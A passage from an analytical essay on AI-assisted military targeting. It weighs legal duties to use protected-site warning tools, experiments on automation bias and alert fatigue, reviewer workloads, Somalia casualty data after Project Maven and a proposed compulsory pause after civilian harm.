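By the same logic, a headquarters that could have received a warning about the clinic will find it harder to argue afterwards that harm to it was unforeseeable. Her example also suggests another useful kind of warning, for lawful targets that a protected site depends on. But Geairon is wary of the models, because data from war zones often leave out improvised repairs and informal aid routes, and planners may overlook serious harm that the model underestimates.

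There are good arguments that the law does not require such warnings. Article 57 places the duty to verify targets on people and does not specify what equipment they must use. Staff who study a fresh image and confirm the building's use with a reliable source have verified the target, whether or not a program flagged it. Feasibility varies from one attack to the next, so requiring a warning function in every attack would fit the rule badly. States have written detailed treaties about particular weapons and could have written one about targeting software, but have not. An automatic duty to use the function might discourage forces from buying it, since a force without it would avoid the obligation. A poor function could also make verification worse by taking analysts' time away from better checks.

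These objections rule out a duty to use every available warning function in every attack, but not a narrower duty. If a function is already installed, tests show that it finds protected sites that other checks miss, and staff have time to investigate its flags, then leaving it off or ignoring its flags is very hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible". The case is much weaker for a function that nobody has tested, and weaker still for one that the armed force would have to buy. No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions. A breach would not necessarily be a crime, since, as Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike*, not every violation of the law of armed conflict is a war crime.

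### Is an unexplained flag a "doubt"?

Suppose a tool labels the ammunition store a "possible protected site" without giving a reason, while the officer's record calls the building military. Nasu and Watts hold that the presumption in Article 52(3) arises when indications about a target are mixed, and this conflict might seem to qualify.

Whether a flag raises enough doubt to trigger the presumption depends on how often the tool is right. If 27 per cent of its flags are correct, a flagged target has roughly a one in four chance of being a protected site, and it would be odd to say that leaves no doubt. The doubt might even be "substantial" in the British sense. If the tool is set so sensitively that only 5 per cent of its flags are correct, a flag alone is weak evidence. An armed force that deploys a tool without measuring this rate makes it hard for its officers to know when the presumption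 arises.

This matters less while there is still time to check. The duty to verify applies with or without doubt, so the officer should first find out why the tool raised the flag. Wolf similarly argues that a person who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes in nominating targets needs to see at least some of the data behind the nominations. If the tool confused the site with a clinic of the same name in another town, the flag no longer gives any reason for doubt. But if the flag came from a health ministry list with the right address and last year's date, the officer has a specific doubt that someone has to resolve.

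The law is hard to apply when nobody can explain a flag and a check finds no evidence either way. A state that follows the Protocol must then decide whether enough doubt remains to presume civilian use, and its lawyers can reasonably disagree if the tool has a poor record. Under the US Manual, a commander who had honestly tried to verify the target and still believed it was military could probably go ahead with the attack. A commander who dismissed the flag without checking would have a much weaker claim to good faith, even if the tool had often been wrong.

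## Do people heed machine warnings, and do they stop looking when none comes?

A warning tool can fail because people ignore its flags, or because they stop looking for themselves when it raises none. Researchers have run experiments on both problems, but the military experiments mostly test how people respond to advice. The best evidence on what people do when no alert comes is therefore from medicine.

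### Two errors and their opposite

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as when the software nominates the clinic as an ammunition store and the analyst approves it without opening the recent image. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an analyst who would have noticed the patients' entrance without the tool sees no flag and moves on to the next folder.

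Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it reliable. For example, an analyst might dismiss a correct flag because it came from software.

Trusting a machine too much and rejecting its correct output have both probably cost lives in war. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The missiles' automated identification system had failed, and crews were used to leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

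### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Kahn and her co-authors tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or younger and had some university education.

Participants saw pictures of aircraft and used the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, a teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first one. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right. In the control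 rounds, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

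The paper also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful. The AI should have been right in about half the rounds, so these figures would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, although they had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right without help. The count probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had no answer to change.

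Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested teammate as for one still in testing, and it hardly mattered whether the teammate was human or AI. The public barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. This suggests that officers may make good use of a tool's test results if they are shown the results.

The cadets in the experiment were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and nobody's life was at stake. They were also better at the task from the start than the public, who got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right. West Point's training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment did not test errors of omission and cannot show whether a cadet would notice a school that the software had not flagged.

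The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In it, reliance on AI rose and then fell as people's knowledge of AI increased. The estimated chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least AI background, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The figures include switches to right answers, so they measure reliance rather than error. They suggest that a short introductory course might make analysts trust a tool too much.

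*Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting by using a replica of a military decision support system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

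In the experiment, distrust of the software made people more cautious, which is reassuring for tools that recommend strikes. The same distrust could be dangerous if the software were warning against a strike. The experiment did not test warnings, and Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

In a third military experiment, labels like those from image-recognition software had no statistically significant effect on whether officer cadets chose to shoot or hold fire, whether the labels were right or wrong. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian cadets short films of a person approaching friendly troops, some with correct labels, some with deliberately wrong ones and some with none. But the researchers had told the cadets that labels could be wrong,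 and the cadets could usually see for themselves whether the person held a rifle or a camera. An analyst looking at a clinic's roof can't see the patients inside, so a label would add more information and be harder to check.

These experiments count against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. They were all short, though, and months of routine use might change people's habits.

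### When no alert comes

The clearest evidence on missing alerts comes from Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They gave 120 medical students nine invented patients each, with a list of medicines to prescribe. Every list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The software behaved differently from one patient to the next:

| What the software did | How often students overlooked the dangerous drug |
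|---|---|
| Checked nothing, and the students knew this | 49.1% |
| Gave a correct alert | 8.3% |
| Gave no alert about the dangerous drug and a false one about a safe drug | 77.8% |

Correct alerts worked very well. But when the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug, students did much worse than with no software, even though the researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check the program's built-in drug reference. Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no significant difference.

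The false alert may explain part of the harm, because students may have stopped searching once they had found one supposed error. A targeting tool could cause the same problem if it flagged the school next door but not the clinic. Students also withheld the safe drug after 64.3 per cent of the false alerts. In targeting, this would mean dropping a lawful target because of a false alarm.

Experienced doctors also miss more cancers when an AI fails to flag them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, studied five radiologists who read chest X-rays with a sham AI that wrongly labelled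 the images of four patients with lung cancer "normal". The radiologists failed to order a follow-up scan in 2.7 per cent of readings of these images without the AI, and in 20.7 to 33.0 per cent with it, depending on how the results appeared.

Both studies were very small and contained far more AI errors than is normal in a hospital, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain. An imperfect tool can still do good overall, as in a much larger Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also in Sánchez's review. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI support.

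### How a useful tool can make things worse

An invented example shows how a tool could do harm even if all its flags were correct. Suppose a target list contains 20 protected sites with stale records, and analysts working alone catch 14 of them. The headquarters then installs a tool that flags 10 of the 20, and the analysts confirm all 10. If they now search the unflagged sites less carefully and find fewer than four of the other 10, they catch fewer sites than they did without the tool.

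If the analysts keep checking everything as carefully as before, and the tool's errors are unrelated to theirs, the tool will flag half of the six sites they would have overlooked, raising the total caught from 14 to 17. If the analysts look only at flagged sites, they will catch at most 10, four fewer than with no tool.

In practice, analysts would probably pay some attention to unflagged sites, but less than before. The total is then:

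sites caught = 10 + (10 × share of unflagged sites that analysts still catch)

If analysts still catch 70 per cent of the unflagged sites, the total is 17. If they catch 40 per cent, it is 14, the same as without the tool. The breast-screening readers' detection rate fell to 39 per cent on cancers the AI missed. If analysts did as badly on unflagged sites, the total would be 13.9, so the tool's ten correct flags would bring no benefit.

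A tool that catches more sites leaves less room for this harm:

| Sites the tool flags, out of 20 | Total if analysts check as before | Total if they check only flagged sites | Share of unflagged sites they must catch to reach 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.8 | 6 | 57% |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 18.2 | 14 | 0% |
| 18 | 19.4 | 18 | 0% |

A tool that flags at least 14 sites can't lower the total as long as analysts heed its flags. But people may relax more with a better tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

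A hospital faces the same choice if it lets radiologists skip the images that an AI has judged clear. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* applies this rule to past breast-screening results. The AI would have ruled out 223 cancers, including 141 that radiologists had caught. Radiologists had missed another 66 cancers that the AI would have kept for them to read. Even if they found 70 per cent of those 66 on a second look, they would find 95 fewer cancers overall. That loss is small relative to the 85,220 examinations that nobody would have had to read, so a hospital short of radiologists might still be tempted to adopt the rule.

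The invented total of 17 also assumes that the tool catches sites the analysts would overlook. If the tool and the analysts depend on the same database, the tool might flag only sites that the analysts would have caught anyway, and the total would stay at 14. The gain also shrinks if several people already check each target. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, the programs flagged 24 bleeds on brain scans that the first radiologist had overlooked. The second radiologist found 16 of them, so the software added 8 bleeds out of 176.

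The analysts' skill could decline as well. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to find growths in the bowel. After AI came into routine use, the share of examinations done without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. If the effect is real, a headquarters' analysts might catch fewer than 14 sites on a day when the tool was unavailable.

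### Why people override alerts

Hospital prescribing software has produced the largest body of evidence on repeated warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent of alerts. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 per cent of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. For drug allergy alerts the share was at least 63.4 per cent, but for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0 to 95 per cent. A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether the users are careless or the alerts are poor.

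Many medical alerts are poor. Reviewers in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* considered only 7.3 per cent of 382 alerts clinically relevant, although the researchers had deliberately chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. People who see too many such alerts may stop paying attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes: overload, when people have too much to sort through, and desensitisation, when they see the same alert repeatedly. A targeting tool could reduce overload by ranking its flags, and avoid desensitisation by not repeating a flag that an analyst has already investigated unless new evidence arrives.

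Labelling some alerts as serious may not be enough to make people heed them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, about 11 per patient. Doctors overrode 98.9 per cent of all the alerts and 98.5 per cent of those for life-threatening reactions.

Doctors accept narrower alerts much more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined a warning about common painkillers, shown only for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63 per cent, and the rate did not change significantly from 2020 to 2024. It ranged from 43 per cent in rheumatology to 96 per cent in emergency medicine.

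The patient's history mattered even more. Doctors accepted only 40 per cent of these alerts if the patient had taken such a painkiller before, while the study's counts imply a rate of about 96 per cent for other patients. An earlier dose without harm is some evidence that the next one will be safe. Targeting staff may reason the same way about a building that has already passed several reviews, as the school in Minab had, even if every reviewer relied on the same old record.

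The timing of an alert also affects whether people heed it. A hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart for one purpose and dismissing an alert about something else. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors, reports that nurses sometimes even disabled the alarms.

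The exact percentages would not carry over to a military headquarters. A doctor can override an alert, watch the patient and stop the drug if something goes wrong. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for overriding. A missile strike can't be reversed, so some overrides that are sensible in a hospital would be reckless in targeting. Doctors also often learn what happened to the patient, while analysts may never find out who was in a building. But if about a quarter of a targeting tool's warnings were right, as in the earlier invented example, its warnings would be more reliable than many hospital alerts.

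People pay less attention to warnings that are usually irrelevant, and specific warnings keep their attention for longer. This pattern probably carries over to targeting. CNN reported that commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, which fits the pattern, but CNN's sources blamed haste and did not mention alert fatigue.

### Which design remedies have evidence behind them

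Designers could require the analyst to record what the building appears to be, and the date of the latest evidence, before seeing the tool's output. This should help most with errors of omission, because the analyst has to look at the building before knowing whether the tool has flagged it, but there is little direct evidence. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies of lung scans and found that AI improved detection whether radiologists saw its results during their own reading or afterwards. The data did not allow a direct comparison of the two orders. Everyone in the West Point experiment answered before receiving advice, so it can't show whether answering first helped. Analysts might make only a token first judgement if they know the tool's answer is coming.

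Showing reasons with a flag has somewhat better support. In one session of Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, the sham AI drew a box around the suspicious area in each image it labelled abnormal. When the AI wrongly labelled a cancer patient's image "normal", radiologists failed to order a follow-up scan in 20.7 per cent of readings in this session, compared with 33.0 per cent in a session without boxes. These wrongly labelled images had no box, so the researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved radiologists effort and left them more attention for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

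Reasons can also make people trust a tool without making them better at judging it. Sánchez warns that this may happen when software generates an explanation after reaching its answer, because the explanation need not reflect how the software got there. In the Israeli experiment, the detail that removed distrust made people more willing to approve strikes based on the software's information, which helps only if that information is correct. This is another reason for a targeting tool to show the source itself, such as a dated entry in a health ministry list, so that the analyst can check it.

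Hiding that a flag came from software would probably achieve little. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 correct AI flags. In seven of these cases they knew that the first reader was an AI, and in the other six they did not.

Another remedy is to require a written reason for overruling a flag, which turns the flag into a contest. Hospital records are discouraging. In the study of 101,492 allergy alerts, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (42.8 per cent), followed by "Chart Review: No Action" (29.1 per cent). Neither shows that the doctor thought about the patient. A targeting tool could instead prompt for a fact the analyst has to look up, such as the date and source of the latest evidence of military use. This seems more promising than a menu of stock phrases, but none of the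 studies discussed here tested it.

Keeping a record also changes how people decide. In a study by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists followed the AI's false alarms in 86.0 per cent of readings when told its results would stay on file, compared with 80.5 per cent when they believed the results would be deleted. They may have felt safer agreeing with a machine whose answer was on record. If analysts responded the same way to flags about protected sites, they would ignore fewer correct warnings but drop more lawful targets. The same pressure would be harmful if the tool also recorded that it had found no cause for concern, because an analyst with doubts might then keep quiet. Designers should therefore avoid giving the tool any output that looks like a clearance.

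A headquarters could also plant test cases, such as a known school with a false military record, and count how many the analysts catch. The medical experiments used planted errors to measure people's attention, but there seems to be no trial showing that planted errors keep users of decision support alert. Training alone is not a reliable substitute. Sánchez reviews a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

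Planted cases would be worth using even if they served only for measurement. They could show how often analysts still catch a protected site that the tool fails to flag, and whether the tool in the invented example does good or harm depends on that rate. Users can't easily judge this from experience. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Test cases should stay in a separate copy of the targeting system, because a fictitious target in the live system could reach a missile crew.

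The simplest remedy is to display what the tool has not checked. Lyell and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. Students who knew the software was checking nothing overlooked 49.1 per cent of the dangerous drugs, compared with 77.8 per cent when it was running but failed to warn them. The false alerts account for some of this difference, and students without help still overlooked nearly half, so such a display can't replace a check. It could at least correct false expectations, such as the reported belief among some Central Command staff that Maven would flag stale intelligence. For the clinic, the screen might read: "No-strike list: no match. Latest image: not compared with older images. Public sources: not searched."

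## Can warnings be acted on at the speed of AI-assisted campaigns?

People need time to investigate a warning, and recent campaigns have moved fast. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026). The Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) puts the total number of targets struck at more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In Syria in 2015, approving a single target could take more than 45 days.

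The 45 days is how long one target waited, but many targets can wait at once. A headquarters could give every target 45 days of scrutiny and still strike 1,000 of them in a day, if it started early enough. According to the Department of War (2026), General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the attack on Iran followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. The pace of the strikes therefore doesn't show how long anyone had to check the targets.

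Once a prepared target list runs out, staff have to find new targets during the war and can't spend years studying them. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources, cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, summarised a Washington Post investigation for Air & Space Forces Magazine. The investigation found that the Israeli military used AI tools in Gaza to generate targets and keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting a list it had compiled over years. The military also reportedly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept per high-level Hamas operative from one to 15, so AI is not the only possible explanation for the harm to civilians. The Israeli military says that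 human analysts make the final decision on targets and that their decisions comply with the law, but this does not establish how long an analyst spends on each target.

### How many reviewers would it take?

In the earlier invented example, 1,000 targets produced 67 warnings, 18 of which were right. Investigating all 67 at half an hour each would take 33.5 hours. One reviewer can investigate 24 warnings in a 12-hour shift. Ten reviewers can investigate 240 in a shift, and would finish the 67 in about three and a half hours.

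A single reviewer would still have 43 warnings left at the end of the shift. If the reviewer took the warnings in random order, about 12 of the 18 protected sites would be among those left unreviewed. Central Command's civilian-harm team reportedly had ten people before the Pentagon's staff cuts and one after, the same staffing levels used in this example.

The number of reviewers needed depends on how sensitive the tool is and how long each check takes. This table uses the same invented detection rates as before and assumes all the work has to fit into one 12-hour shift.

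| Warning threshold | Warnings per 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed at 30 minutes each | Reviewers needed at two hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 22 | 1 | 4 |
| Medium | 67 | 3 | 12 |
| Low | 166 | 7 | 28 |
| Very low | 412 | 18 | 69 |

Even 12 reviewers are few compared with the staff that Maven is supposed to save. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that about 20 people using the system matched the output of a cell of more than 2,000 in 2003. An armed force that assigned a small part of the staff it saved to checking could investigate every warning at the medium threshold on the busiest day of the war.

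Most days would need far fewer reviewers than the first. At the campaign's average pace of 340 targets a day, the tool would raise about 23 warnings, just under one shift's work for one reviewer. The first day's targets had probably been in preparation the longest, so one person could have cleared their 67 warnings in three shifts during the week before the war.

These are minimum numbers. Reviewers get tired, and a long run of false alarms may make them careless. Some checks also involve waiting for a new satellite image or an answer from another agency, and extra reviewers don't shorten that wait. The order of the work matters too, because a warning is useless if the reviewer reaches it after the strike.

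A headquarters with too few reviewers could start with the warnings that two methods both raised, about 18 in the earlier calculation. If the methods' mistakes are unrelated, one reviewer could investigate all of these warnings in nine hours and find more than twice as many protected sites as by investigating 24 warnings chosen at random.

### When the hurry is a choice

About 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were "dynamic", which the Department of War says means they appeared once aircraft were already in the air. IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran* reports that US forces "immediately addressed" them. Staff presumably planned for the other 9,000 or so, roughly 70 per cent, in advance.

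A dynamic target can be a fixed one, such as a building that an analyst has only just noticed, and a building will normally still be there in an hour. For fixed targets, most of the time pressure comes from the attacker's own schedule. The United States chose the date of its attack on Iran, the number of targets for the first day and the number of people who would check them.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a force cannot use a time shortage it created to excuse failing to take precautions. The organisation accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints. But if a force chooses an AI-assisted method that shortens the time for checking targets, it remains responsible for that choice.

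This is persuasive for most buildings, but an attacker can have good military reasons to strike many targets at once. Hitting air defences and missile launchers on the first night protects aircrews and reduces the enemy's ability to strike back. Some fixed targets are urgent too, since troops can empty an ammunition store once they know a war has begun. But these reasons apply only to particular targets. The school in Minab was listed as a military site, but no public account suggests that anything there was about to be fired. If planners had moved all 67 flagged targets in the example to the second day, the other 933 strikes could have gone ahead on time.

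There is also some doubt about how much the speed achieved. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The war was still going on in late November, months after the target list had mostly run out. Delaying strikes on a few dozen buildings by a day would probably have made little difference to the war's course, although commanders in February could not have known that.

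### When the target moves

A rocket launcher that is about to fire leaves targeting staff much less choice. If it stops beside a clinic, they may have a few minutes to act, and a half-hour investigation would come too late to protect the people the rockets are aimed at.

However, the clinic stays in place even when the target is a moving launcher, so staff can verify the protected sites in an area before the fighting reaches it. The tool can then look up the launcher's surroundings in seconds, and reviewers would do most of their work before the emergency. This fails for a clinic that opened in a tent yesterday, and it doesn't help with mistakes about the launcher itself.

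Shabibi reports that during the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. No list of protected sites could have included this vehicle, so the only useful check would have been a closer look at who was in it. It isn't clear whether the commander had time for one with a raid under way 300 metres away.

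Even troops under fire sometimes have more time than they seem to. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 with two F-16 fighters. The convoy came under fire from four directions as it entered a town, and the rules allowed the pilots to bomb the buildings. They held back because the fire was doing little damage and the bombs would probably have hit neighbouring homes. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Soldiers might have died during the wait if the enemy's aim had been better.

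### Deptula's objection

Retired general David Deptula doubts that civilian checks have a place in a war with China, where he expects up to tens of thousands of targets a day. Many would be ships in an invasion fleet, transport links or buried command centres, and he thinks civilian harm would be a much smaller concern with such targets than in an Afghan town. He also argues that restrictions lead to deaths, as he believes they did when US forces passed up the chance to kill Mullah Omar. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth took a similar line on Iran, promising "no stupid rules of engagement" (SOF News, *Operation Epic Fury Update*, 2026).

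The number of targets is probably the weaker part of this objection. At the invented medium threshold, 10,000 targets a day would produce 670 warnings and 335 hours of work, enough to occupy 28 reviewers. That many skilled analysts would be hard to find in a major war, but 28 is a small number for a force that can attack 10,000 targets in a day. Ships at sea would also trigger fewer warnings than buildings in a town, and staff can study targets such as bridges, railways and command centres for years in peacetime.

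Deptula may be right that a war with China would involve fewer mistaken records, because US intelligence has long paid more attention to China than to Iran's navy. But his point about buried command centres concerns civilians near a correctly identified target, not a school that the database wrongly lists as a command centre.

His argument about lives is harder to answer. An enemy commander who escapes may go on to kill people, and those deaths don't appear in any count of civilian harm from US strikes. Still, the delays he describes came from much heavier restrictions than a warning. Early in the war in Afghanistan, the head of Central Command had to approve every bomb. In Syria, some targets required complete certainty that no civilian harm would result. Taking half an hour to find out what a building is used for is a much lighter restriction than either. His objection applies more directly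 to the 49 false alarms in the example, because each lawful target that reviewers wrongly drop may leave weapons or troops in action.

The anonymous Pentagon official who argued that relying on speed puts civilians at higher risk also warned Air & Space Forces Magazine that Chinese jamming and false navigation signals could make weapons aimed at military targets hit civilian ones. A warning that the target itself is protected wouldn't prevent such accidents, but searching the surrounding area could at least show planners which targets are near a hospital, so they could choose a weapon that is harder to jam.

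### What happened in Somalia

There is very little data on whether AI-assisted targeting has increased harm to civilians. The main attempt to measure this is Shabibi's study for Airwars, also published in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). It uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when Maven's image recognition reached a US base in Somalia. The figures in the first three rows below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, and the last row is calculated from them.

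| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate for the other 19. The change in the rate is also less certain, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so few that chance alone could explain the rise to one in five.

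The study can't show that Maven caused either change, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it and the rules changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that US forces could then kill anyone they judged to belong to the insurgent group al-Shabaab, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. According to Bot Mutiny, strikes had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. All of this could have increased strikes and deaths without any AI.

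The causes are even harder to separate because the new designation came about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period already includes some strikes under the looser rules. The death counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' minimum as 71 deaths since 2007, compared with an official count of two. The new study's minimum is 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has presumably revised its records.

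The Intercept article acknowledges that AI's role is almost impossible to establish from public data. It concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which is a weaker claim than saying Maven increased it. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but these figures can't confirm or refute that. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the necessary records. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, notes that the US command for Africa stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, which leaves outsiders with even less data.

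The Maven of 2017 searched drone footage for targets and was not a tool for warning about protected sites. Still, the figures illustrate how a faster campaign could outweigh the benefit of a useful warning tool. Suppose warnings had halved the earlier death rate, to about 0.2 civilians per strike, while the number of strikes still rose to 153. About 30 civilians would have died, compared with 25 before.

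### A compulsory pause after grave harm

Brian Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, proposes that Congress require three responses to credible evidence of grave civilian harm from a campaign: a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and the approval process, and a public explanation of what the system did. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development, but it would not require a suspension.

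Hudson compares the rule to an "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than its operators agreed to tolerate, they stop releasing new features until they fix the problem. The comparison is imperfect because the existing service normally keeps running, whereas Hudson would suspend the system itself.

The best argument for making the pause compulsory is that a command in the middle of a campaign has strong reasons to carry on. Larry Lewis, the CNA researcher who proposed alerts to prevent civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Official checks are also slow. The United States accepted the death toll from its April 2025 strikes in Yemen only in a report that became public in August 2026, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). At that pace, a pause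 that depended on an official finding would have come long after the 38-day campaign in Iran ended.

Credible early evidence could have triggered a pause much sooner. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). About 12,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets were still to come. But a lower standard of evidence would make the rule easier to abuse, since an enemy could stage or exaggerate an incident to get a pause.

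The proposal is vaguest about which missions are "comparable". Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so suspending it would have disrupted the whole campaign. It might not have protected civilians either, because staff working by hand would have used the same old database, without any warnings the software could provide. Human Rights Watch goes further than Hudson and wants an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on safeguards. That could end the use of AI to nominate targets but still allow a tool that only warns against them.

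A narrower pause would better fit the apparent cause of the Minab strike. Central Command could have stopped attacks on buildings with old records until someone had checked each one against recent images and public sources, while continuing to strike launchers and air defences. Resolving Maven's existing warnings would not have been enough, since it reportedly raised none about the school. If 500 of the remaining targets had similarly old records and each took half an hour to check, ten reviewers would have needed about two days, during which Iran could have emptied some real depots.

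## Should the tool be able to hold or refuse a strike?

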